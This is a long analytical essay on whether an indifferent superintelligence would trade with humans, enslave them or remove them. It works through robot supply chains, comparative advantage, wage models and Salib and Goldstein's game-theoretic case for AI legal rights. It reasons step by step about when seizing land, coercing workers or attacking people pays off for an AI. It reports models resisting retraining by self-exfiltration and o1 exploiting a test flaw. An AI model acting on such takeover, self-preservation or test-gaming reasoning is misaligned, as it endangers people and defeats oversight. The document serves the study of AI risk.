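A superintelligence in a data center would at first rely on people to keep the power on. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to run mines, chip plants and power stations, and control the robots that maintain them. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty.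 Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee suggests a similar number even for a society where an AI makes all the important decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces, because people would still have to do physical work such as mining and maintaining cables.

Chip-making may be the hardest work for an AI to take over, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on what the industry's technicians know, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by reading and by trial and error. A superintelligence would presumably learn much faster than people, though it would still have to wait for each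 test run to finish.

The supply chain for robots is also spread across several countries. MERICS reports that China made about 90 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025, but that its manufacturers rely on Nvidia's chips and software. One German and two Japanese companies supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement. An AI that seized every robot factory in China would therefore still need workers elsewhere. The American energy sector also needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 because of AI, according to Fortune (2026).

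There are still few robots to take these jobs. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. More than 60 per cent were for entertainment, research or collecting data, and only 13 per cent, or about 2,900, were for manufacturing. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the firm counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Counterpoint expects 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025. Shipments would pass ten million a year in 2031 if they kept tripling, or in 2034 if they doubled each year. Lee objects to such projections on the grounds that robots whose elbow motors wear out in a week aren't much use, however many there are.

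The software that controls robots is improving quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can also control robots. Williams describes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) how it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. On 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, it succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time. ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time two months later and unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. This fits Cotra's view that software has held robots back more than hardware has.

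Robots are further behind on speed and reliability. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder, while a BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part. The robot company Figure says its humanoids completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that BMW, which is testing one of Figure's robots in South Carolina, admits it is slower than the workers there. Lee expects simpler machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest. An AI that relied on such machines would still need some human workers, though fewer than today.

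### Pay, deception or force

An indifferent AI that needed human workers would probably begin by paying them. People already work for wages, and many would not need to know that their employer was an AI. It could hire them through an ordinary company and lie about the purpose of, for example, a power station. Force would be much harder to hide. An AI without robots would also need human guards for millions of workers, and a way to control the guards.

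The zinc town shows how cautious a patient AI might be. Suppose it expects its own machines to bring in 200 tonnes a year before long. With a discount factor of 0.99, that future output is worth about 20,000 tonnes now. Forcing the miners to work instead of hiring them would bring in an extra 20 tonnes this year. If the AI would be shut down when caught, force would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of being caught by less than about 0.1 percentage points. The AI therefore has good reason to treat its workers well for now, but they can infer almost nothing from this about what it will do once the machines are running.

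Force becomes more practical as the AI needs fewer people. Cotra points out that if it needed only hundreds or thousands, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Cotra also thinks that an AI could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical work. Slavery seems most likely while the AI still relies on humans after a takeover, because people can no longer switch it off and it doesn't yet have the robots to do without them. This period might last a few years if Cotra is right about the pace of automation, or decades if Lee is right.

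Even then, the AI would not need everyone. Forty million workers would be about half of one per cent of humanity. The AI's need for them would protect other people only to the extent that the workers relied on those people for food, spare parts or medical care. That might include many people, since chips and electricity are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, but it would be hard to argue that it includes everyone.

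### Breeding more useful humans

An AI could breed or engineer humans to be stronger and more obedient, or to need less food, much as people bred wolves into dogs. But this would be slow, because humans take nearly twenty years to grow up, while hens can reproduce within a year of hatching. On Cotra's forecast, the AI would have its own robots before the first engineered children grew up. Even Lee's fifty years would allow only two or three generations. Drugs, implants or intensive persuasion would work faster because the AI could use them on adults.

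Lee suggests that the human hand may keep an advantage over machines because living tissue repairs itself. That would be a reason to use living tissue, but not necessarily people. Cotra thinks an AI might develop small, self-copying machines based partly on biology, which could heal without needing housing or sleep.

The comparison with dogs is optimistic in any case. Many dogs live well because their owners are fond of them, but an indifferent AI would not be fond of humans. Aristotle thought that tame animals were better off under human rule because it preserved them. Human rule has also preserved meat chickens, but some of them now have breasts so large that they cannot walk. A human population that an AI had bred for its own purposes might likewise survive for a very long time without faring well.

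### From useless to free

If machines do everything better than people once the transition is over, a superintelligent AI would gain more from using machines than from forcing people to work, so it would have no reason to enslave them for their labour. This doesn't show that it would leave them free, because it could still want other things they have. People live on land, use energy and own materials such as zinc, and instrumental convergence gives the AI a reason to want such resources.

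Becoming useless can even put people in more danger. At the same discount factor as before, the zinc town's machines are worth 20,000 tonnes. Before replacing the miners, the AI has to subtract the cost of clearing the town and whatever the miners would have gone on earning for it:

| What the AI gains from the miners each year | Value of keeping them | Replacement is worthwhile if clearing the town costs less than |
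|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes, as slaves | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 tonnes, as hired workers | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | 20,000 |

If the AI had to give up 19,000 tonnes to clear the town, it would spare miners who earned it something and remove miners who earned it nothing. Those miners would also have lost the power to strike. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there would be far fewer cows if people could make meat and milk without them.

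The AI might also neglect people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports an economist's argument that most jobs will stay human because they are not worth the trouble of automating. People whom the AI ignored could go on farming, teaching and cutting hair for one another. But even if the AI had no reason to automate a barber's job, it might still want the barber's street as the site for a power station. The barber would also have to live with the AI's heat and pollution, which Cotra thinks might become bad enough that the AI itself would have to adapt.

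Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well. The efficiency argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong. An AI might leave people alone because removing them would take more resources than their land was worth, or because it had better sites elsewhere. Both reasons would apply even if humans made excellent slaves.

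## Comparative advantage and where it fails

A superintelligence might gain by trading with people even if it did everything better than they did. This follows from the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo illustrated in 1817 with English cloth and Portuguese wine. Some writers on AI treat the law as a reason to expect peace. Critics accept the theorem but question whether its premises would hold for a superintelligence.

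### Ricardo's result

Suppose two parties can each make two goods in a fixed amount of working time, and the time each party needs per unit of a good stays the same however much it makes. A party's opportunity cost of one unit of a good is the amount of the other good it could have made in that time. If the two parties' opportunity costs differ, then at any price between them both can have more by trading than by working alone. Each sells the good it makes at the lower opportunity cost, and both can gain even if one party is worse at making both goods.

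For example, the AI and the people of the zinc town might both be able to mine zinc and make pump parts:

| | Zinc per hour | Parts per hour | Opportunity cost of a tonne of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 tonnes | 100 | 10 parts |
| Townspeople, all together | 1 tonne | 2 | 2 parts |

The AI is ten times better at mining and fifty times better at making parts. The townspeople still have a comparative advantage in zinc, because they give up only 2 parts for each tonne they mine, while the AI would give up 10. Suppose they trade zinc for 5 parts a tonne. In 100 hours the townspeople mine 100 tonnes and trade them for 500 parts, although they could have made only 200 themselves in that time. The AI makes the 500 parts in 5 hours, but would have needed 10 to mine the zinc.

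*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* retells Ricardo's example, in which England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for cloth and 80 for wine. Portugal is better at both, but both countries still gain from trade. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, each ends up with a unit of both. England works 200 hours instead of 220, and Portugal works 160 instead of 170.

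The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall applied comparative advantage to AI in 2007, arguing that even AIs far more productive than people would do better to trade with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) that Hall expected powerful AIs to behave ethically in order to gain from trade.

The economist Smith (2024) makes a more careful case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but points out that it will always need computing power, which is limited and which people don't need for their own work. Suppose a gigaflop of computing produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would be wasteful. The human doctor therefore keeps the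 job despite being five times worse at it, and might earn $2,000 an appointment in a society that AI had made enormously rich.

Smith assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. For comparative advantage to protect people from a superintelligence that owns itself, four more things have to be true:

1. The AI can only trade with people or leave them alone.
2. It has no better use for the land, energy and materials that people use.
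3. It gains more from a trade than it spends on reaching an agreement and checking the work.
4. People earn enough to live on.

### Trading, abstaining and taking

Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison makes sense only if both parties own themselves and can choose to be left alone. In the essay's example, an evil Ricardo builds a model in which the dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still use comparative advantage to decide which country should make wine, but the Portuguese might get nothing for their work. Similarly, an AI that enslaved the zinc town would still send the townspeople down the mine, but it wouldn't give them the 500 parts.

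The theorem therefore gives an indifferent AI a reason to trade with the town rather than ignore it, but no reason to prefer trade to taxing, enslaving or replacing the townspeople.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how much more an AI could gain by stealing a person's energy than by trading with them. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. The AI saves 10 joules by trading, but it would gain 10,000 by stealing the person's energy, enough to make 500 videos.

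An AI in this position would attempt a theft even if it was very likely to fail. The essay supposes that the person can make 100 videos a day and that the world lasts one day, and concludes that the AI would try even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure assumes that a failed theft loses the AI only one video. If the AI would otherwise have bought all 100, trading would have saved it 1,000 joules, compared with a million from a successful theft, so the break-even chance is one in 1,000. Both figures assume that nobody punishes a failed attempt.

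Rich countries mostly trade with poor ones instead of conquering them. According to the essay, this is because hardly any country is better than another at everything, and because most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over. Governments also fear the damage of war and have to win over their own elites and voters. A superintelligence with its own robots would have fewer of these reasons for restraint, though it might still worry about damage. If people already had secure protection against seizure, such as enforceable property rights, the superintelligence would have to trade for what they owned.

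### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and considers leaving a hole for Earth. The light it would give up, as a share of the Sun's output, is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit:

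πr²/(4πd²) = r²/(4d²).

Here r is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ and applies it to the $170 billion fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, which gives $77.18. Arnault would not necessarily send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford to.

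Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem and gives an example in which trading hot dogs and buns cuts one country's working time from 26 hours to 25 and another's from 50 to 45. But he argues that to pay for Earth's sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could. He compares offering to pay for the sunlight to trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault for a cookie, which would work only if Arnault valued the cookie that highly and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

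People would find it very hard to keep all of Earth's sunlight by trading their work for it. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and eight billion human bodies run on about 0.8 terawatts. Even an AI that valued human work could keep the workers alive on much less than Earth's full share and use the rest itself.

The argument also assumes that some AI will always want more energy. Yudkowsky expects this because a company that built an undemanding AI would go on to build a more profitable one that tried harder. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed some of this persistence in a computer security test. When the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, the model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but rather weak evidence that an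 AI would want all of a star's energy. Bostrom's example of an AI that endlessly rechecks its 32 paperclips suggests, though, that even an AI with a modest goal might use a lot of energy.

### Horses and conquered peoples

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but people still sent them to glue factories. Smith explains that horses needed urban land for stables and a lot of human care, and that both had become more valuable in other uses. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark (2007), Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He observes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

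*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theorem never applied to horses, because they belonged to their owners and couldn't refuse to work. That is correct, but a superintelligence that could take whatever it wanted might put people in the same position.

Yudkowsky's other example is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but might gain more by taking their land. Colonists traded with them extensively, especially for furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency. Although the two sides could communicate and each had goods the other wanted, the colonists still took most of the land. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, conquerors have sometimes taken both the land and the labour of the people living on it.

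### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put this reasoning into a formal model. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score for the final state of each one. The agent chooses actions in every region to maximize the total score. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score. Actions may require or produce resources, such as energy or a particular technology.

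Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it preserves the resources it uses and produces extra ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Suppose the region where people live offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then includes getting resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

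Their simplest example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose its own region reads 0000 and the people's region reads 1001. If the agent only wants 1s in its own region, it will burn all four of the people's bits and use the energy to turn its own into 1111. If it values 1s equally in both regions, it will still burn or change the two 0s in the people's region. The pattern 1001 disappears in both cases, so an agent that has its own preferences about the people's region is not much safer for them than one that has none.

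When its conditions hold, the theorem rules out only that the agent ignores people, because buying zinc from them is also a way to get resources from their region. Whether the agent trades or uses force depends on which brings in more, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a sufficiently powerful agent would do better by force. They note that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in plants and other living matter, so removing people would have to take a very large amount of resources for the agent to leave this energy alone.

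However, the model doesn't show how many resources the AI would need to remove people. If people could destroy the AI's machines, seizing their land might use more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and that the model covers other agents only if the AI can predict the results of dealing with them.

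### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that this is because nobody can explain an offer to an ant. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning and surveillance, and people would happily give them sugar to stay out of kitchens. A superintelligence could explain its offers to people, so on this view its power wouldn't prevent trade.

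One reply is that ants lack understanding as well as language. Even if an ant could talk, it couldn't report that a shipyard was building a new kind of submarine, because it doesn't know what a submarine is. People might be just as unable to understand some of what a superintelligence wanted. They would also be so slow that the AI might finish a job before a person had read the instructions.

Trade could also fail because the AI can't trust the people it hires. Suppose that hiring 100 miners is worth 20 tonnes of zinc a year to the AI, but that one of them will wreck a machine worth 30 tonnes. If the AI can't tell which one, it does better to hire nobody. Trust matters less for goods that people make on their own premises and that the AI can test on delivery, such as zinc, so people would probably find it easier to sell the AI these goods than to work inside its factories.

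Communication also doesn't make force less attractive. Masters could talk to their slaves and still owned them. Beekeepers' relationship with bees looks a little like trade, but they breed the bees, take their honey and may leave them cheap syrup in exchange. Grace's argument is a good answer to the claim that weakness alone prevents trade, but it doesn't show that the stronger side would trade when it could take what it wanted.

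### A wage too small to live on

An AI always has other things it could do with its computing power, and Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this to the argument about ants. They discuss Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, which works out what people would earn if computers could do every kind of work and the amount of computing kept growing. For people whose most computing-intensive work has been automated, the wage settles at

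wage = A × C,

where C is the amount of computing needed to replace a worker and A is the value of what a unit of computing produces. An employer asked to pay more than this would use computers instead.

In Smith's example, a human appointment is worth a fifth of an AI appointment, so using the human doctor saves a fifth of a gigaflop. If a gigaflop could earn $2,000 elsewhere, the doctor's job would be safe, because replacing the doctor would use $400 of computing to provide a service worth $200. If chips became so plentiful that a gigaflop earned only $50, the same computing would cost $10, and nobody would pay the doctor more than that.

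Restrepo also explains why people would not keep whole areas of essential work, as a simple reading of Ricardo might suggest they would. If AI did some of the essential work and people did the rest, AI's output would grow with the supply of computing while people's output stayed the same. Growth would stall unless AI did the people's work as well. People might keep work that growth doesn't depend on, possibly including crafts and hospitality, but only if they earned less than A × C for it. Otherwise AI would take it over too.

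Restrepo nevertheless expects workers as a group to earn more than they did before AI, because they could always withdraw into a zone without it and produce what they used to. An efficient economy would already have set up such a zone if it made workers better off. But Restrepo admits that this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, since people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that scarce minerals could still limit growth, and that today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so comparing full automation with none may be misleading.

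*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that automation first raises wages, by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then lowers them, as too many people compete for too few tasks. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages start to fall when machines can do around 83 per cent of tasks, and they drop by about 85 per cent. After that, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does. The outlook is worse if a fixed resource such as minerals holds back growth. These results alone do not show that wages would fall below subsistence, because the basic model does not include the cost of living.

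A small example does include it. Suppose the AI can replace a day of someone's work with machines that use 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It offers the worker goods worth 8 kilowatt-hours, and the worker, who could make only 3 alone, accepts. The AI gains 2 and the worker gains 5. But the land that feeds one person could produce about 47 kilowatt-hours of solar electricity a day, on the same assumptions about crops and panels as before. If the AI can rent any land it likes, the worker has to pay 47 kilowatt-hours a day for land to grow food, falls 39 short, and starves despite gaining from the trade.

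### Rising opportunity costs

Smith's best reply is that AI still has opportunity costs when it is cheap. As AI becomes more plentiful, society gets richer and spends more on whatever AI does best, so using AI for anything else means giving up more. Smith concludes that no amount of computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant.

This may be true, but it doesn't settle whether people could afford to eat. If energy becomes more valuable to the AI, the worker's 8 kilowatt-hours will buy more computing, but the rent on the field will rise too. Higher opportunity costs help people only when the AI is short of something people don't need. Smith suggests chip factories, citing a rule of thumb that their cost doubles every four years. If chips are the bottleneck, the AI will value human help without competing for every field.

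In a new introduction for the essay's 2026 repost, Smith stressed that the optimistic conclusion depended on such limits. Smith now describes the main economic danger as AI using up the land and energy that people need, and recommends laws limiting how much of either data centers can take. Such laws are sensible for AI that people control, but they would constrain a superintelligence that had already escaped human control only if it chose to obey them.

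### Owning the field

A worker who owned the field would be much better off. They could eat what grew there, or rent the field out for 47 kilowatt-hours a day and buy food with the income. Restrepo argues that even without any income from computing, people's combined income from work and land would still rise, provided they owned the land. Nearly all other income would go to the owners of computers, and Restrepo suggests sharing it through a universal income or treating computing as a public resource.

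Ownership would also let people sell to each other. *What will remain for people to do* argues that some customers will prefer a human to a machine and that some moral decisions will need a person. Korinek and Suh similarly find that wages could keep rising if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. An indifferent AI wouldn't care whether a human did these jobs, so the demand would have to come from other people with something to spend.

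This makes the distribution of property matter a great deal. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour, and comparative advantage provides no answer. Even owners could lose everything by selling their land to an AI that was much better at bargaining and persuasion. The theorem also assumes that the AI has to respect property, which is useful to its owners only as long as that holds.

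### Mosquitoes and the falling cost of removal

In an online forum debate in 2025, a defender of trade used mosquitoes to strengthen the argument about ants. If mosquitoes could keep an agreement, the defender argued, people could offer them stored blood in exchange for not biting, and would probably find this cheaper than exterminating them. Critics replied that technology would make extermination easier. The defender answered that technology would also make stored blood cheaper, so anyone who expected extermination to become the cheaper option had to explain why its cost would fall faster.

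This is a good answer for mosquitoes, because people only want them to stop biting. If supplying blood and exterminating mosquitoes both become half as expensive, whichever was cheaper stays cheaper. But as one critic pointed out, an AI that removed people would spend resources on it only once and could then use their land and energy indefinitely.

Suppose that people's work is worth 30 tonnes of zinc a year to the AI, and that paying and dealing with them costs 10. Without them, it could get 40 tonnes a year from the site, but removing them would cost 2,500. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant yearly income is worth 100 times its annual amount:

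| Both costs, compared with today | Value of trading | Value of removing people |
|---|---|---|
| The same | (30 − 10) × 100 = 2,000 | 40 × 100 − 2,500 = 1,500 |
| Half | (30 − 5) × 100 = 2,500 | 40 × 100 − 1,250 = 2,750 |
| A tenth | (30 − 1) × 100 = 2,900 | 40 × 100 − 250 = 3,750 |

The two costs fall at the same rate, yet the AI switches from trade to removal. As both approach zero, its choice depends only on whether people's work is worth more to it than the site. If their work were worth 45 tonnes a year, the AI would prefer trade in every row. However, their work can't be worth more to the AI than the cost of getting the same work from machines, which better technology would probably lower too.

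## Repeated trade under law

Trade with people might earn a superintelligence little in any one year, but small gains add up if the trade lasts long enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that an AI with its own goals would lose many years of trade if it attacked people.

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A destroyed victim can't retaliate later, so an attacker will be deterred only if it would lose something else by attacking.

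### Property that fights back

Salib and Goldstein blame the law for much of the danger. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its own goals after someone deletes or retrains it. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but the AI might retaliate against anyone it expected to side with the company, which could mean all of humanity.

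There is some evidence that models resist. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, when the model had information about a new training objective, it took 35 to 80 per cent of its opportunities to copy itself out of the company's control. Without that information, it did so 0.5 per cent of the time. Taking an opportunity that researchers provided is far less extreme than attacking humanity, but the result supports the assumption that an AI may act to protect its goals.

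Threatening such an AI with fines would achieve little, since it already expects deletion. A more obvious remedy is to give it a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans can still exploit the AI by making it work almost entirely for them. With the AI's payoff first, their numbers are:

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
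| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. This outcome is peaceful, but the peace depends on the payoffs. Suppose that a lone attacker in the original game gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI will obey only if humans give up more than 1,000 of this, which leaves them with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better to leave an obedient AI alone, but an AI that expected this would attack. With these payoffs, no version of the right produces peace. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans lose whatever it gains from the right.

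Sekatskaya proposes a social contract that gives AIs at least two rights. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and each AI would own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Sekatskaya argues that a violent takeover would then be an inefficient way for an AI to protect itself. That may be right for an AI that wants only to survive, but a secure AI could still want other resources, such as the zinc under a town. The proposal also partly shares the weakness that Salib and Goldstein identify, because people who protect an AI from deletion get nothing in return except the hope that it won't attack.

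### Contracts small enough to enforce

Ordinary sales can be prisoner's dilemmas too. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do. If one of them cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes cheats pay what they owe plus legal costs, a cheat gets only 2, and both sides do better by honouring the deal.

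A court could not enforce a treaty in which humans and an AI promised not to destroy each other. If the AI broke the treaty and won, no court would remain to hear the case, and perhaps no human to bring it. If humans broke it and won, the AI would no longer exist to sue. Courts could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine formula, because they would still exist if either side cheated. Salib and Goldstein therefore seek peace through a long series of small contracts.

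In their repeated game, each side chooses in every round between trading and attacking. Trade earns each side 3 and lets the game continue. An attack ends the game, with the same payoffs as in the one-shot version. Each side's total from trade first exceeds what a lone attacker would get after 1,667 rounds, when it rises from 4,998 to 5,001.

The result is a stag hunt rather than guaranteed peace. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better to attack as well, since that gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. How much trust it needs depends on the value of continued trade. If trade is worth X in total and the AI puts the probability that humans will trade at q, trading is worth qX on average and attacking is worth 1,000 + 4,000q. Trading is therefore better if

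q > 1,000/(X − 4,000).

For cooperation to be the AI's better choice, it must be 99.9 per cent sure that humans will cooperate if it expects 1,667 rounds, just over 50 per cent sure if it expects 2,000, and about 17 per cent sure if it expects 3,334. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is the natural choice because it yields so much more than conflict. They cite risk dominance, a standard under which the better move in a symmetric game like this one is the one that does better against an opponent equally likely to make either move. By that standard, the AI should cooperate only if it expects more than 2,000 rounds.

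Contracts are of little use to an AI without other rights. If it could not own property, anyone could take what it had earned. Salib and Goldstein point to Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there because they could not collect debts from merchants in prison. If people could destroy the AI at will, their offers would be more like threats, so it also needs the right to sue for damage (a tort claim).

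Property also gives the AI something a court can take away. Salib and Goldstein would use this to impose duties on AIs, such as keeping records of how they used their computing power. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, since any of these could help an AI become too strong for the arrangement to work.

In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Salib why reputation wouldn't do the same job as law, since people often honour agreements that nobody would take to court, and a company that cheats can expect complaints. Salib replied that reputation works best in close communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that large deals between strangers need courts. Apple, for example, would struggle to do business if anyone with the passwords to its bank accounts could legally empty them.

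### How patient the AI has to be

The figure of 1,667 rounds treats a gain in the last round as worth as much as a gain today. With a discount factor of d per round, trade is worth 3/(1 − d) in total, even if it lasts forever. This is more than 5,000 only if

1 − d < 3/5,000, or d > 0.9994.

Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds. This is true only if d is above the threshold. If d is 0.9995, cooperation overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds. If d is 0.999, trade is never worth more than 3,000, so cooperation never overtakes attack.

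This requirement is more demanding the longer a round lasts. Salib described the game to Filan as one where the two sides wake up every day and decide whether to trade or fight. A daily discount factor of 0.9994 compounds to about 0.80 over a year, so even a fairly impatient AI would keep trading. If a round lasted a year, the AI would have to value next year's gains at 99.94 per cent of this year's. In general, the gain from a round of trade has to exceed 1 − d times the value of a successful attack, where d is the discount factor per round. An AI with an annual discount factor of 0.99 would keep trading if it gained more than 50 a year.

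The payoffs are only illustrative, so neither the threshold of 0.9994 nor the figure of 1,667 rounds is a forecast. The important comparison is between how much the AI earns from people in a year and how much it could take from them. A superintelligence might gain the Earth's land, energy and minerals by attacking, whereas trade might get it some maintenance work on its servers.

An AI would have more reason to keep the peace if the gains from trade grew. If they rose by 0.05 per cent a round, trade would be worth about 5,994 instead of 3,000 to an AI with a discount factor of 0.999. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become enormous over time, since each exchange makes both sides richer. But richer people would also own more for the AI to take. If the value of an attack grew as fast as the value of trade, the AI might profit more by waiting to attack than by attacking now or trading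 forever.

A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the AI is perfectly patient, but in every round there is a 0.1 per cent chance that people will stop being useful to it. Trade then has an expected value of 3,000, so the AI attacks. It would keep the peace only if the chance were below 0.06 per cent, in which case trade would last more than 1,667 rounds on average.

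### When both sides can see the end

Salib and Goldstein say that their main result holds only if the game has no fixed last round. In their appendix, however, they find that players cooperate in a game that both know will last three rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 4 a round, a lone attacker finishes with 10, and two attackers finish with 2 each. Three rounds of cooperation earn each player 12, which is more than a lone attacker gets, so both cooperate to the end.

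This works because the payoff of 10 for attacking replaces everything the attacker has already earned instead of adding to it. A player who has earned 8 in the first two rounds would gain only 2 more by attacking in the third, but 4 more by cooperating. But conquest doesn't normally wipe out the winner's earlier gains. An AI that attacked would still have whatever it had made with the computing time it had already bought and used.

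If attackers kept their earlier gains, attacking a peaceful opponent in the third round would bring the total to 18, compared with 12 for cooperating. Both players would therefore attack in the third round. Knowing this in the second round, each would expect to earn 4 from trade and then 2 from the fight, which is less than the 10 from attacking first. They would therefore attack in the second round too, and in the first for the same reason. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

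The same correction affects the longer game. If attackers keep what they have earned, reaching round 1,667 does not remove the incentive to attack, because an attack would still add 5,000 to the AI's total. Each time the AI considered attacking, it would hold back only if it expected future trade to make up for the gain it was passing up. It cannot expect this if it knows which round is the last, however far away that round is. Salib and Goldstein use a version of this argument against a simple right not to be deleted. They argue that an AI has a reason to attack now if it expects people to withdraw the right eventually.

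Salib agreed with Filan that if everyone can foresee a date when trade will give way to war, the two sides should start the war now. Filan suggested that such a date might well be foreseeable. AIs are easier to improve than people, he argued, so they will eventually be strong enough to take whatever people have. People would then want to strike while they still could, and the AI would want to strike before they did. Salib replied that strength alone doesn't determine when trade ends, because comparative advantage might keep people useful to an AI that was better at everything.

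But Salib also said that it must not be obvious that people will stop being useful. Filan joked that people should perhaps avoid investigating this, or at least keep the answer from the AI. Hiding it would be very hard, because a superintelligence could probably forecast the value of human labour much better than people could. If it expected that value to disappear within a few decades, the argument from endless trade would give it no reason for peace. It might still delay an attack, since it could become stronger in the meantime.

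### Slavery as a third choice

Salib and Goldstein count "total control" of an AI as an attack. They also count any AI strategy that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. Enslaving everyone would therefore be an attack, and in their model an attack brings a one-time gain and ends the game. But slaves keep working, so a master would gain in every round, much as a trading partner would.

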